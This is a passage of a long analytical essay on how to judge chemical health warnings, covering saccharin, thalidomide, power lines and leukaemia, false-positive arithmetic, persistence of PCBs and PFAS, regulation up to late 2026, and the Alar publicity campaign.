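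IARC moved saccharin from Group 2B to Group 3 in 1999, citing the differences in urine between species. The National Toxicology Program removed it from its list in 2000, and Congress abolished the warning label later that year. California delisted it in 2001 (OEHHA, *Saccharin Delisted Effective April 6, 2001*, 2001). The EPA classed discarded saccharin as hazardous waste until December 2010 (KUNC, *saccharin sweet now comes without hazardous baggage*, 2010), 33 years after the FDA proposed its ban.

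In CSPI's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, Michael Jacobson, who ran the consumer group, disagreed, citing tumours in other organs of animals and the National Cancer Institute's study. Both points are weak. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted the bladder results but had found no convincing link with cancer in other organs. The National Cancer Institute's study divided thousands of people into many subgroups, and a study that does this will usually find an excess of cancer in some of them by chance.

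### Harms that nobody could explain

Many of the worst chemical hazards were discovered without evidence of mechanism, although the saccharin case makes such evidence look indispensable. Benzene was known to cause leukaemia in workers before any laboratory had used it to produce cancer in animals. Doll showed the lung cancer risk to asbestos workers long before biologists understood how the fibres cause tumours.

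Thalidomide is the most striking example of a warning that proved right before anyone knew the mechanism. The drug does little to the offspring of rats and mice, and Japanese researchers identified the protein it attaches to only in 2010, 49 years after doctors warned about it. If governments had insisted on knowing the mechanism before acting, the drug might have stayed on sale for another half-century.

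Arsenic caused skin cancer in people, yet Hill noted in 1965 that nobody had been able to produce the same effect in any other animal. The Office of Technology Assessment found that researchers had first identified most of the major human carcinogens, including cigarette smoke, sunlight and nickel, in people. One exception was vinyl chloride, which caused cancer in rats a few years before doctors noticed liver tumours in the workers who handled it.

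Besides lacking a known mechanism, these cases all involved very strong associations. Hill's nickel workers had 16 times the expected number of lung cancers, and thalidomide caused malformations that doctors hardly ever saw otherwise. A modest hidden bias can easily produce a twofold excess, but it would have to be enormous to produce a sixteenfold one.

### Power lines and childhood leukaemia

The association between power lines and childhood leukaemia was modest. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children in Denver who had died of cancer were two to three times as likely as other children to have lived near wiring that carried high currents. They inferred the strength of the magnetic fields from the wires outside and did not measure it. David Savitz and colleagues repeated the study in Denver in the 1980s and found a weaker link.

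In 2000, Anders Ahlbom and colleagues pooled nine studies from several countries. Children whose homes had average magnetic fields above 0.4 microtesla had twice the usual risk of leukaemia. But fewer than one child in a hundred lived in such a home, so the result was based on only 44 cases. IARC put these fields in Group 2B soon afterwards.

No one has found a mechanism by which the fields from power lines could cause childhood leukaemia. The fields are far too weak to break chemical bonds, and the currents they produce in a child's body are smaller than the body's own electrical noise. Animals that spent their lives in much stronger fields did not get more leukaemia. The association itself began to look odd in 2005, when Gerald Draper and colleagues found a higher risk in England and Wales among children born close to high-voltage lines and, to a lesser degree, among those born 200 to 600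 metres away, where the line adds almost nothing to the field in a house. Newer studies that Aryana Amoon and colleagues pooled in 2022 showed no excess.

One likely explanation for the earlier results is that poorer families, who more often lived near busy wiring, were less willing to join the healthy comparison group. That would have made such wiring look rarer among healthy children than it was.

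Physicists had said from the start that the findings must be wrong, and Savitz (2021), in *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality*, objects to their reasoning. If a study finds an association where there is no cause, the error comes from a flaw in the study, such as biased selection or poor measurement, and not from the physics. Savitz therefore holds that epidemiologists should judge a study only by its methods, whether or not its findings agree with biology, and that reviewers should treat the biology as separate evidence when they weigh everything together, as IARC does.

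That is right about where the error must lie. But a reader of a single study usually can't see all its flaws, and has to estimate how likely a hidden one is. The physicists had a good reason to think one was very likely.

### The arithmetic of false findings

A simple formula shows how much that reason is worth. It needs three numbers. The power of a study is the chance that it will detect a real effect. The error rate is the chance that it will report an effect where none exists, conventionally 5 percent. The prior is the probability that the effect is real before anyone does the study. The share of positive results that are true is then:

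power × prior ÷ (power × prior + error rate × (1 − prior))

Suppose epidemiologists test 1,000 suspected links, with a 50 percent chance of detecting each real link and a 5 percent chance of reporting each false one. If the prior probability that a link is real is 10 percent, they detect 50 of the 100 real links and report 45 of the 900 false ones, so 53 percent of their positive results are true. If the prior is 50 percent, they detect 250 of the 500 real links and report 25 of the 500 false ones, so 91 percent of their positive results are true.

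Evidence about mechanism raises or lowers the prior. Showing that a chemical damages DNA in exposed workers might raise it from 10 to 50 percent. Proof that the tumours in rats depend on rat urine would lower it, perhaps to 1 percent. The table uses the same power and error rate throughout.

| Prior | True after one positive study | True after two independent positive studies | Negative studies that miss a real effect |
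| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 6% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 34% |

If a link has a 10 percent prior probability, a second positive study raises its probability as much as mechanism evidence that lifts the prior to 50 percent. This is why the lack of a known mechanism did not matter for nickel or asbestos, where the associations were so strong that chance and ordinary bias could hardly explain them.

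Agreement between studies is weaker evidence if they share a bias, because they are then not independent. Hill described a study that asked hospital patients with ulcers about recent family crises and compared them with patients in for hernia operations. A man whose wife has just left him may put off a hernia repair but can't put off treatment for a perforated ulcer, so the study would link crises with ulcers however often anyone repeated it. The power-line studies have the same problem if many of them recruited families in the same biased way.

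Bias also makes the false positive rate much higher than 5 percent. If the rate is really 20 percent, and a link had a 10 percent chance of being real before the study, a positive result is right only 22 percent of the time.

### Boffetta against Blair

Epidemiologists disagreed publicly about these odds. In *False-Positive Results in Cancer Epidemiology* (2008), Paolo Boffetta, the critic of the HERP index, and colleagues argued that their own field was especially prone to false positives. They thought researchers over-interpreted new findings, partly because they wanted to improve public health, and then played down inconsistencies and conflicts with other evidence. They called for more modesty and asked journals to print a study's weaknesses prominently.

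Blair and colleagues (2009), in *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives*, accepted that false positives happen but called Boffetta and colleagues' attack unbalanced and potentially harmful to public health. They complained that it made serious charges with few examples and left out the false negatives that the same weaknesses produce. For instance, a study that measures exposure badly mixes exposed and unexposed people together, which usually makes a real effect look smaller. They also argued that one mistaken study does not lead to bad policy, because public-health bodies weigh all the evidence. *IARC Monographs*, a 2015 defence of IARC's methods, makes the same point about the agency's panels.

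*Epidemiology, Public Health, and False-Positive Results* (Cetta, Benoni and colleagues, 2010), a letter about the exchange, mentioned a review by John Ioannidis of 39 famous randomised trials, the type of study that doctors trust most. Later research had replicated only 19 of them, although nobody had seriously retested some of the others. But the review also covered six famous studies without randomisation. Later research contradicted five of them or found smaller effects, which supports Boffetta, although six studies is a very small sample.

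The table suggests that the two groups were worried about different studies. When researchers test hundreds of foods and chemicals for links with dozens of cancers, the prior is low and most of the positive results will be false, as Boffetta warned. The prior is high when doctors already have good grounds for suspicion. By 1977, for example, they knew that benzene damaged bone marrow and had been reporting leukaemia in exposed workers for decades. A positive result is then unlikely to be false, but a third of the negative studies would be missing a real effect, so Blair's complaint matters more.

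### Where mechanism evidence went wrong

Mechanism evidence has helped most in applying rodent results to people, where there may be no human data and the doses differ enormously, though its record there is mixed. In 1997 IARC put the most toxic dioxin in Group 1 despite limited human evidence, because dioxin acts through a receptor that works in much the same way in people and animals. In a review published in 2012, IARC judged that the human evidence had become sufficient, which supported the conclusion it had drawn from the mechanism.

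IARC also downgraded DEHP, a chemical that softens vinyl, but later reversed that decision. DEHP causes liver tumours in rats and mice, apparently by activating a receptor that has much less effect in human livers. For that reason, IARC moved it from Group 2B to Group 3 in 2000, a year after doing the same for saccharin. In 2007, Japanese researchers gave DEHP to mice bred without the receptor, and the mice still developed liver tumours. Earlier research had shown that the receptor mechanism existed but had not ruled out others, and IARC moved DEHP back to Group 2B in 2011.

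A plausible mechanism can also make a weak association look much stronger than it is. People who eat plenty of beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, get less lung cancer, and the pigment neutralises molecules that damage DNA. In two large trials in the 1990s, researchers gave beta-carotene supplements to smokers and other people at high risk of lung cancer. Those who took the supplements got 18 percent more lung cancer in one trial and 28 percent more in the other.

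Critics who say that a warning has no mechanism may mean that nobody has found one. This was true of thalidomide, and it is weak evidence of safety. They may instead mean that well-tested science makes any mechanism very unlikely, as with power lines. That is a strong reason to doubt a reported doubling of risk, though it would not justify ignoring a sixteenfold increase.

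## Whether persistence and accumulation predict the verdict

Researchers needed about two decades to explain why saccharin caused tumours in rats, and 49 years to find the protein that thalidomide attaches to. But chemists can often estimate before a substance is sold how long it will last in soil or water. If warnings about long-lasting chemicals are usually right, persistence gives governments an early clue that doesn't depend on understanding the harm. The European Environment Agency suggested using persistence and bioaccumulation as clues to dangers that nobody has yet imagined.

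At first sight, the record suggests that persistence and accumulation do predict the verdict. DDT, PCBs, the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, and PFAS (the "forever chemicals", which include PFOA) all last for years, and the warnings about each were right about at least one serious harm.

### The Stockholm Convention's tests

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 limits DDT to disease control. *Persistence Assessment of Chemicals* lists 186 parties to the treaty. A government that wants to add a chemical must offer evidence under the four headings in the treaty's *Annex D*.

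| Property | Evidence the treaty asks for |
| --- | --- |
| Persistence | A half-life of more than two months in water, or more than six months in soil or sediment |
| Bioaccumulation | A concentration in fish or other aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water, or, without such data, a log Kow above 5 |
| Long-range transport | Measurements far from any source, or monitoring or models that show it could get there; if it travels by air, a half-life there of more than two days |
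| Harm | Evidence of harm to people or the environment, or toxicity data that point to it |

Kow is the ratio of a substance's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat, to its concentration in water. A log Kow of 5 means the concentration in octanol is 100,000 times that in water.

A government can offer other evidence of persistence or build-up if a chemical doesn't meet the numerical criteria. This was necessary for PFOA, which attaches to proteins in the blood instead of dissolving in fat. Fish lose it quickly through their gills, but people retain it for years. A chemical can also meet the criteria without being dangerous, if it lasts in sediment, builds up in fish and travels by air but never reaches a harmful level anywhere remote. Some chemists fear that D4, an ingredient of silicones, may be a false positive of this kind.

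The treaty's list can't show whether persistence predicts harm, since a chemical needs evidence of harm to get on it.

### How a small release becomes a large stock

A chemical with a fixed half-life loses the same share of its stock every year, namely 0.693 divided by the half-life in years (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). If factories release it at a steady rate, the stock grows until the yearly loss equals the yearly release:

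final stock = yearly release × half-life ÷ 0.693

Suppose factories release 100 tonnes a year of each of two chemicals, one with a half-life of 10 days and the other with a half-life of 50 years.

| Stock in the environment | 10-day half-life | 50-year half-life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 10 years of release | 4 tonnes | 930 tonnes |
| After 50 years of release | 4 tonnes | 3,600 tonnes |
| Final level | 4 tonnes | 7,200 tonnes |
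| 50 years after release stops at the final level | None | 3,600 tonnes |

The short-lived chemical reaches its final level within months, so anyone who measures it in the second year knows how bad things will get at that rate of release. The long-lived one has reached only half of its final level after 50 years.

Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019) ran a similar calculation on a model world with air, sea and soil in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* They gave otherwise identical chemicals half-lives of 2 days and 2,000 days. Stocks of the short-lived chemicals levelled off after 20 days. Stocks of the long-lived ones levelled off after 33 to 49 years and were by then more than 500 times larger. They were not 1,000 times larger, as the half-lives were, because much of the long-lived chemical sank into the deep ocean or deep soil. When releases rose for ten years and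 then fell for ten, the level of a long-lived chemical kept rising for more than four years after releases peaked.

The same formula works for the human body. After utilities in Ohio and West Virginia began filtering PFOA out of drinking water, the level in residents' blood fell by half in about 2.3 years. At that rate, a person who takes in the same small amount every day ends up carrying about 1,200 days' worth. Female rats get rid of PFOA within hours, so a person on the same daily dose carries far more of it. Comparing only daily doses will therefore badly underestimate human exposure.

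The formula has limits, though. A chemical with a 50-year half-life that escapes at one kilogram a year never exceeds 72 kilograms worldwide, which would be harmless for most substances. The stock also differs from the dose people receive, since much of it may lie in deep mud, where it reaches nobody.

### PCBs

Companies began making PCBs in 1929. These oils hardly burn, conduct electricity badly and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers put them in transformers and capacitors, and later in paints, sealants and carbonless copying paper. World production eventually reached about 1.3 million tonnes. Factory workers developed severe acne in the 1930s. In 1937, after several workers had died, Cecil Drinker of Harvard reported liver damage in rats exposed to PCBs and related chemicals. These warnings concerned the workplace, and few people considered the risk to the public.

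In 1964 Sören Jensen, a chemist in Stockholm, was measuring DDT in Swedish wildlife when he kept detecting other substances he couldn't identify. They survived treatment with strong acid and also turned up in museum feathers from eagles that had died in the 1940s, before farmers used much DDT. Jensen identified them as PCBs and announced the result in 1966. He had found them in pike from many parts of Sweden, in eagles, and in hair from himself, his wife and their baby daughter. The discovery proved that exposure was widespread, but not that it was harmful.

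In early 1968 hundreds of thousands of chickens died in western Japan after eating feed that contained a by-product of rice-bran oil. Within months, people who had cooked with oil from the same factory developed severe acne, dark patches on the skin, swollen eyelids and numbness, and some women gave birth to babies with discoloured skin. PCBs had leaked into the oil from a heating pipe. About 14,000 people reported symptoms, and the government eventually recognised more than 2,000 victims of Yusho ("oil disease").

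Yusho did more than any experiment to turn governments against PCBs, but it was partly misleading. Heat had converted some of the PCBs in the pipe into furans, close relatives of dioxin, and researchers later attributed most of the poisoning to the furans. The victims had also swallowed far more PCBs than anyone got from fish. Better evidence about ordinary exposure came later. Baltic seals with high levels of PCBs often had blocked wombs and could not breed. In 1996 Joseph and Sandra Jacobson reported on 212 Michigan children, many of whose mothers had eaten fish from the Great Lakes. At age eleven, the small group with the highest exposure before birth scored about six IQ points below the others.

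Japan stopped producing PCBs in 1972 and a year later passed a law requiring companies to test new chemicals for persistence and bioaccumulation. Sweden restricted PCBs at about the same time. An American ban on their manufacture took effect in 1979, 13 years after Jensen's announcement, which was a faster response than lead or asbestos received.

The ban worked faster in people than in some wildlife. PCBs in the breast milk of Stockholm mothers fell by about 70 percent between 1972 and 1997, because fresh releases had stopped and mud was burying the PCBs already released. Killer whales have fared much worse because they live long, eat at the top of the food chain and pass PCBs to their calves in milk. In 2018 Jean-Pierre Desforges and colleagues used a population model to predict that PCBs threaten the survival of more than half of the world's killer whale populations over the next century.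 The prediction depends on how far results from other mammals apply to whales.

PCBs also remain in old equipment. The Stockholm Convention set deadlines for countries to stop using PCBs by 2025 and to deal with the waste by 2028. In 2022 Lisa Melymuk and colleagues estimated that more than 10 million tonnes of contaminated oil and equipment remained and that most countries would miss the 2028 deadline. Cousins and colleagues cite an estimate that PCB contamination may have cost the European Union as much as €75 billion between 1971 and 2018.

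### PFAS in blood

PFAS contain chains of carbon and fluorine atoms, joined by one of the strongest bonds in organic chemistry. Companies have made them since the late 1940s to repel water and grease and to withstand heat. Manufacturers used PFOA to help make Teflon, and used the related compound PFOS in stain repellents and firefighting foam.

Donald Taves, who studied water fluoridation, found in 1968 that human blood contained fluorine in an organic form, which fluoridated water could not explain. In 1976 he and two colleagues tentatively identified some of it as PFOA. Little public research followed for more than twenty years, although manufacturers were testing their own workers' blood. In 2000 the American company 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, and a year later John Giesy and Kurunthachalam Kannan reported finding PFOS in wildlife, including polar bears, from many parts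 of the world.

The best evidence on health came from a study that DuPont agreed to pay for when it settled a lawsuit with residents. Its Teflon plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, had released PFOA, which the company called C8, into the air and the Ohio River, and the chemical had reached the drinking water of six districts. In 2005 and 2006, about 69,000 people gave blood samples and medical histories. Their median PFOA level was 28 nanograms per millilitre, about seven times the level in other Americans.

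Three epidemiologists whom both sides had approved then spent several years on the data. David Savitz, who had studied power lines in Denver, was one of them. They had to say whether a link between PFOA and each disease was more probable than not. Of more than 50 conditions, they decided in 2011 and 2012 that six had a probable link:

- high cholesterol;
- thyroid disease;
- ulcerative colitis;
- high blood pressure in pregnancy;
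- kidney cancer;
- testicular cancer.

With that many conditions, one or two would be expected to look like harms by chance alone. Some of the six links also rest on few cases, and the follow-up study behind the testicular cancer result had 17. Later research supports some links better than others. In 2021 Joseph Shearer and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute tested blood that people from across the country had given years before diagnosis. The quarter of people with the most PFOA in their blood had more than twice the kidney cancer risk of the quarter with the least. But a 2023 study of 530 American airmen with testicular cancer found a link with PFOS and none with PFOA.

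IARC put PFOA in Group 1 in 2023, partly on evidence about mechanism, although its panel called the human evidence on kidney and testicular cancer limited. That classification vindicates the warning that PFOA is hazardous. IARC put PFOS in Group 2B. How much harm PFOA does at today's levels is less clear. The average American now has between one and two nanograms of it per millilitre of blood serum, far less than the people near the plant had. The European food-safety agency thinks even low levels matter, because children with more PFAS in their blood make fewer antibodies after some vaccinations. In 2020 it used that effect to set a weekly intake limit of 4.4 nanograms per kilogram of body weight for four PFAS combined.

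### The rules in late 2026

In April 2024 the EPA set the first national American limits on PFAS in drinking water, measured in parts per trillion. It estimated that the rule would cost about $1.5 billion a year and bring quantifiable benefits of about the same amount. In May 2026, under a new administration, the EPA proposed to undo part of the rule.

| Chemical | Limit set in 2024 | EPA's proposal of May 2026 |
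| --- | --- | --- |
| PFOA and PFOS | 4 each | Keep the limits, but let utilities apply for two more years, until 2031 |
| PFHxS, PFNA and GenX | 10 each | Remove |
| Mixtures of those three and PFBS | A combined index | Remove |

*EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reports that neither proposal was final on 21 November. The EPA had already asked a federal court to strike down the limits it wants to remove, arguing that it had not followed the law on public comment when it issued them. That argument has no bearing on whether the chemicals are harmful. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* records that the court refused in January to strike down the limits without a full hearing, and heard the case in September.

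The European Union restricts PFOS, PFOA and some of their relatives, and since January 2026 its member states have had to limit drinking water to 100 parts per trillion of twenty PFAS combined, or 500 of all PFAS. A proposed restriction on thousands of PFAS has been under review since 2021. A committee of the EU's chemicals agency backed it on 19 November 2026, and the legislation should follow in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições* (2026) adds that the committee wants specific exceptions.

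The day before, EU auditors had complained of slow progress. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS* (2026) counts more than 1,400 PFAS in production and use, out of about 10,000 that exist. It finds that many remain unregulated and that a third of member states carry out no checks on the restrictions already in force.

### Should persistence alone be enough?

Regulators usually want evidence of toxicity as well as persistence. Cousins and colleagues think extreme persistence should be enough on its own. They argue that a chemical can do harm in too many ways for any set of tests to rule out. As the chemical builds up, it becomes more likely to reach a level that causes one of those harms. By the time anyone notices the harm, nobody can remove the chemical from the oceans.

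CFCs are an example of a persistent chemical whose danger a toxicity test could not have revealed. They are barely toxic, but they damage the ozone layer. James Lovelock, who first detected them across the Atlantic, wrote in 1973 that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard".

Under the proposal, regulators would first sort the uses of a highly persistent chemical. They would phase out only those that are merely convenient or have good alternatives, and let essential uses continue with tight control of releases. The regulation of detergents is a partial precedent. Detergents in the 1950s did not break down and covered rivers in foam, so in the early 1960s West Germany and other countries made manufacturers switch to degradable ones, at little cost.

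Sand, water and nitrogen also last for ever, but Scheringer and Cousins (2026), in *Is Persistence a Hazard?*, apply their argument only to carbon-based chemicals that are not polymers. They argue that living cells take up nearly all of these chemicals, so nearly all are toxic at some dose, and that persistence raises the dose. That distinguishes these chemicals from sand, but it does not show that the dose will ever become harmful. If the release is small enough, the amount in the environment levels off before then.

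They also point out that the supposedly safe level keeps falling. West Virginia's guideline for PFOA in drinking water was 150 micrograms per litre in 2002, and the 2024 federal limit is 37,500 times lower. Part of that drop reflects policy and better instruments, because the EPA aimed for zero and set the limit at the lowest level laboratories can reliably measure. Limits have also fallen for chemicals that don't last long in the body or in the air. Recommended workplace limits for benzene fell 5,000-fold, and the European limit for bisphenol A fell 250,000-fold.

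Fluoropolymers, the plastics that include Teflon, are a harder case. They may outlast everything else in the PFAS family, but their molecules are too big to enter cells, and surgeons implant some in patients. In 2018 Barbara Henry and colleagues, several of whom worked for the manufacturer W.L. Gore, argued that fluoropolymers meet international criteria for polymers of low concern. Rainer Lohmann, Cousins and others replied in 2020 that an assessment has to cover the material's whole life, including the chemicals factories release when making it and the products of burning it as waste.

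Both arguments fit what happened at Parkersburg. A finished frying pan exposes its owner to very little, but making the coating contaminated the water of tens of thousands of people. The sensible target was the PFOA that leaked from the factory. The annexes to the Stockholm Convention (2019) took a middle course by letting countries use PFOA for a limited period to make fluoropolymers for products such as filter membranes and industrial seals.

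Treating PFAS as one class raises the same difficulty. *The high persistence of PFAS is sufficient for their management* argues for phasing out all non-essential uses, because the vast majority of PFAS either do not degrade or turn into other PFAS that do not. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* adds that researchers have published toxicity data for very few of about 9,000 PFAS, so judging them one at a time could go on indefinitely. This is a good argument for precaution with non-essential uses such as ski wax, but a poor one for concluding that an untested PFAS is as toxic as PFOA.

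### Checking the prediction both ways

If persistence predicts the verdict, warnings about short-lived chemicals should usually fail. The table sorts some familiar cases.

| | Right about a serious harm | Wrong or much exaggerated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-lasting | PCBs, CFCs, PFOA, lead, DDT (birds), asbestos (workers) | Asbestos (most school pupils), silicone breast implants (immune disease) |
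| Short-lived | Benzene, thalidomide, vinyl chloride | Saccharin, Alar, the cranberry weedkiller |

Benzene breaks down in the air within weeks, and the body gets rid of most of it within a few days, yet it causes leukaemia. Thalidomide leaves the bloodstream even faster, but a few tablets at the wrong stage of pregnancy can cause lifelong deformities in the child. Screening only for persistence would have missed both chemicals, because the harm they do outlasts them.

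Saccharin and Alar fit the prediction better. People excrete saccharin within a day or so, sewage works destroy most of it, and the case against it collapsed. Alar breaks down in soil within weeks, and people feared it far more than the risk justified.

Asbestos appears in the table under both vindicated and overblown warnings. Persistence is a property of the substance, so it can't separate a true warning about one exposure from an exaggerated warning about another. The same problem arises with DDT, where the claim about falcons is certain but the claim about breast cancer is not.

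The top row has more true warnings than false ones, but these are cases that people remember. Thousands of persistent chemicals may have caused no harm that anybody noticed. Sucralose, the sweetener in Splenda, passes through people and sewage works largely unchanged and is now in rivers on several continents. Nobody has shown that it does serious harm there. Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) is a very small PFAS that is building up in rainwater. In 2019, Cousins and colleagues cited it as a persistent chemical of low known toxicity. German regulators have since proposed to classify it as toxic to reproduction, so the verdict on it is still open.

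A fair test would take all the chemicals on the market in some past year, sort them by half-life and see which ones proved harmful, but the data for that don't exist. *Assessing the Persistence and Mobility of Organic Substances to Protect Freshwater Resources* found too little evidence to judge the persistence of 41 percent of the chemical structures registered in the EU, and could classify another 32 percent only as "potentially persistent". In *Making persistence assessment work*, Tolls (2022) doubts that there are enough experts to assess the thousands of substances involved. Tolls works for Henkel, a maker of detergents and glues, but the gaps in the data make the doubt reasonable.

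The closest thing to a fresh test came after PCBs. By 1977 at least one scientist had argued in print that persistent materials would build up to harmful levels. Industry nevertheless adopted flame retardants with bromine in place of chlorine, and *The Dose Makes the Poison* notes that these too ended up on the list of persistent pollutants. The prediction held for them and for PFOA. But without a count of the persistent chemicals that stayed harmless, two successes are little evidence of how often it fails.

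### Truer, easier to prove or costlier to ignore

Persistence could make a warning more likely to be true, but only because the dose keeps growing, which supports the claim that people or wildlife are getting enough to be harmed. Exaggerated warnings, such as those about Alar and cranberries, were often weak on that claim. Persistence adds little to the claim that a substance can do harm, since it doesn't make a molecule more poisonous. It is a good reason to take a warning more seriously when the chemical is already known to be toxic and factories release it in large quantities.

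Persistence also makes a true warning easier to confirm, so the record overstates how well persistence predicts that a warning is true. Jensen could find PCBs in old feathers, and Needleman could find lead in milk teeth. A single blood sample from a resident of Parkersburg reflected years of drinking contaminated water, whereas a urine test for bisphenol A mostly reflects the last day's meals.

A rough formula shows how much this matters. Statisticians score the reliability of a measurement from 0 to 1, according to how well repeated samples from one person agree. Under simple assumptions, a study will find

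measured risk ratio = true risk ratio ^ reliability

Measurements of bisphenol A in urine typically have a reliability of about 0.2, while those of PFOA in blood often have a reliability of 0.8 or more. If high exposure to each chemical doubled the risk of some disease compared with low exposure, a study of bisphenol A would report an increase of about 15 percent, and a study of PFOA would report about 75 percent. Most readers would attribute the smaller increase to chance or bias, so only the warning about PFOA would look vindicated, even though both were equally true.

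Being easy to measure also has drawbacks. Laboratories can now find traces of persistent chemicals in almost everyone, and a positive test alarms people whether or not the amount is harmful. Blood levels can also mislead researchers about cause. Diseased kidneys may clear PFAS more slowly, so kidney disease could raise PFAS levels and make the chemicals appear to have caused it. Shearer's study reduced this problem by using blood drawn before diagnosis and adjusting for kidney function.

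The strongest argument is that persistence makes a warning more harmful to ignore. It is the strongest because it follows from arithmetic and needs no list of past cases. Suppose that factories release 100 tonnes a year of a chemical with a 50-year half-life, that scientists prove it harmful after 30 years, and that governments ban it that day. The environment then holds about 2,450 tonnes. If each year's damage is proportional to the amount in the environment, 82 percent of the chemical's total damage comes after the ban. For a chemical with a 10-day half-life, the share is about 0.1 percent.

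The rule p × L > C turns this into a standard of proof. Suppose a short-lived chemical would be worth banning at the outset if it had at least a 20 percent chance of being harmful. A long-lived chemical that did the same damage in the first 30 years, and cost the same to replace, would do about five and a half times as much damage in total, so it would be worth banning at a probability of just under 4 percent. Discounting future damage by 3 percent a year, as economists often do, raises that figure to about 10 percent, half the standard for the short-lived chemical.

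The sum assumes that nobody can clean up the chemical and that people will go on being exposed to it. Measurements of breast milk in Stockholm show that exposure can fall much faster than the total stock. A persistent chemical may also cost more to replace, because people often buy it for its durability. Transformer makers, for example, chose PCBs because the alternative, mineral oil, burns.

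## What campaigners and manufacturers stood to gain

Few people can check a half-life or a tumour count, so many judge a warning by asking who profits from it. Sceptics say campaigners raise alarms because fear brings in donations. Campaigners say manufacturers deny dangers, including some the companies found themselves, to protect their sales. Company files and one publicist's memo let us check both charges.

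### The Alar campaign

In October 1988, four months before it published its report on pesticides in children's food, NRDC hired a publicity firm, Fenton Communications. David Fenton, who ran the firm, later described the campaign in a memo, extracts of which appeared in The Wall Street Journal's *How a PR Firm Executed the Alar Scare* (1989). Fenton wanted to repeat the message in so many places that ordinary shoppers "could not avoid hearing it".

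The firm arranged for the CBS programme *60 Minutes* to break the story in late February, and set up interviews with women's magazines months ahead so that the articles would appear in March. More than 70 journalists and 12 camera crews came to NRDC's news conference the morning after the broadcast. The actress Meryl Streep, who had offered to help, launched a parents' group a week later, timed separately to give the media a second story. Fenton wrote that the publicity was worth many times NRDC's modest outlay, and that the campaign had also brought in "substantial, immediate revenue" for more work on pesticides.

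*Fear Profiteers*, a pamphlet by critics of such campaigns, makes the harshest case against NRDC. It claims that the group used faulty science, which no independent expert had reviewed, to drive a safe and useful product off the market, ruining some growers. Even if that account is wrong, a group that relies on donations has an incentive to announce large risks, because it gains little by announcing a risk of one in 100,000.

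NRDC's *All About Alar* says the report was peer-reviewed and covered 23 chemicals. Others shared NRDC's concern. Meadows recalls that three years before the scare, Gerber, Heinz and Beech-Nut had stopped using treated apples in baby food, and the American Academy of Pediatrics had urged a ban. The EPA had chosen instead to halve the permitted residue, on the advice of eight scientists, seven of them paid consultants to the chemical industry.

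So NRDC amplified an existing warning and greatly overstated the risk. The memo shows that it wanted publicity and money, but nothing in the extracts suggests that its staff privately thought Alar safe. The growers also paid a publicity firm, Hill and Knowlton, $700,000 and set aside $2 million for advertisements.

### How repetition becomes belief

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used Alar to explain how alarms grow. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) starts from the well-known mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. The more often people hear a claim, the more plausible it seems, and the more they repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade and distinguish two processes that drive it.

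In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt the beliefs of others. This is often sensible for each person but can mislead the whole group. Suppose that a spray is harmless and that each parent in a town has looked into it well enough to be right two times in three. The parents announce their views one after another. If the first two both call the spray dangerous, a third who privately thinks it safe will reasonably decide that two opinions outweigh one and call it dangerous too, as will everyone after that. Overall, the town ends up wrong one time in five, however many parents live there. If a hundred parents had instead written down their private views and counted them, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

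In a reputational cascade, people say what they think others want to hear. Once Alar became a question of children's health, anyone who doubted the figures risked looking callous, and no official wanted to tell frightened parents to wait for more research. Some doubters kept quiet, so the public heard a more one-sided story. Kuran and Sunstein see the same pressure in the response to the 1996 crash of TWA flight 800. Officials apparently doubted that terrorists were responsible, but the government soon adopted security measures that cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year.

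Kuran and Sunstein, who took much of their account of Alar from Wildavsky's book, seem to have passed on an unchecked claim themselves. They write that NRDC expected thousands of preschool children to develop cancer by the age of six. But NRDC had estimated how many would get cancer during their lives because of what they ate before six.

The theory explains how an alarm can spread whether or not it is true. This fits Mazur's finding that heavily promoted warnings were no more or less likely to be true than others. Kuran and Sunstein accept that most campaigners probably believe what they say, and that a cascade can overcome public apathy about a real danger. Companies start cascades too, for example by publicising unusually large jury awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. The practical lesson is to count independent sources, because ten newspapers that repeat one report add nothing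 to its evidence.

Kuran and Sunstein wanted to protect policy from these cascades by insulating civil servants from public pressure and setting up an official website that compared risks. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006), a reply to Sunstein's later work, argues that disputes about risk are partly disputes about values, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. That is a good reason to let the public help decide what to do about a risk, but it can't establish how many cancers Alar would have caused.

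### Journalists and researchers

Alar suited reporters because it combined "apples, kids and cancer", as the Los Angeles Times' *Alar Panic Shows Power of Media to Trigger Fear* (1994) puts it. *Newsweek* ran the story before NRDC had released its report. Few outlets compared the risk with others or explained why the estimates differed so much. One defender of NRDC's report, quoted in the American Council on Science and Health's *From the Archives*, said that the report had given the context and most of the press had left it out. The Council answered that NRDC had hired a publicist to get that kind of coverage.

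Reporters also save time by using material that others have prepared. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of stories about suicides at Christmas. Suicides are no more common at Christmas than at other times, but telephone helplines raise much of their money at the end of the tax year and supply the stories. Holmes (1989), writing for the public-relations trade, complains that the media often ask the accused company for its side only after a story has broken.

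The Alar controversy made some reporters more careful. Keith Schneider of the *New York Times* began to ask what data lay behind a claim and what the remedy would cost. NRDC lawyer Al Meyerhoff warned that journalists criticised for one scare may become too timid to report the next danger, a fault he called "crying sheep".

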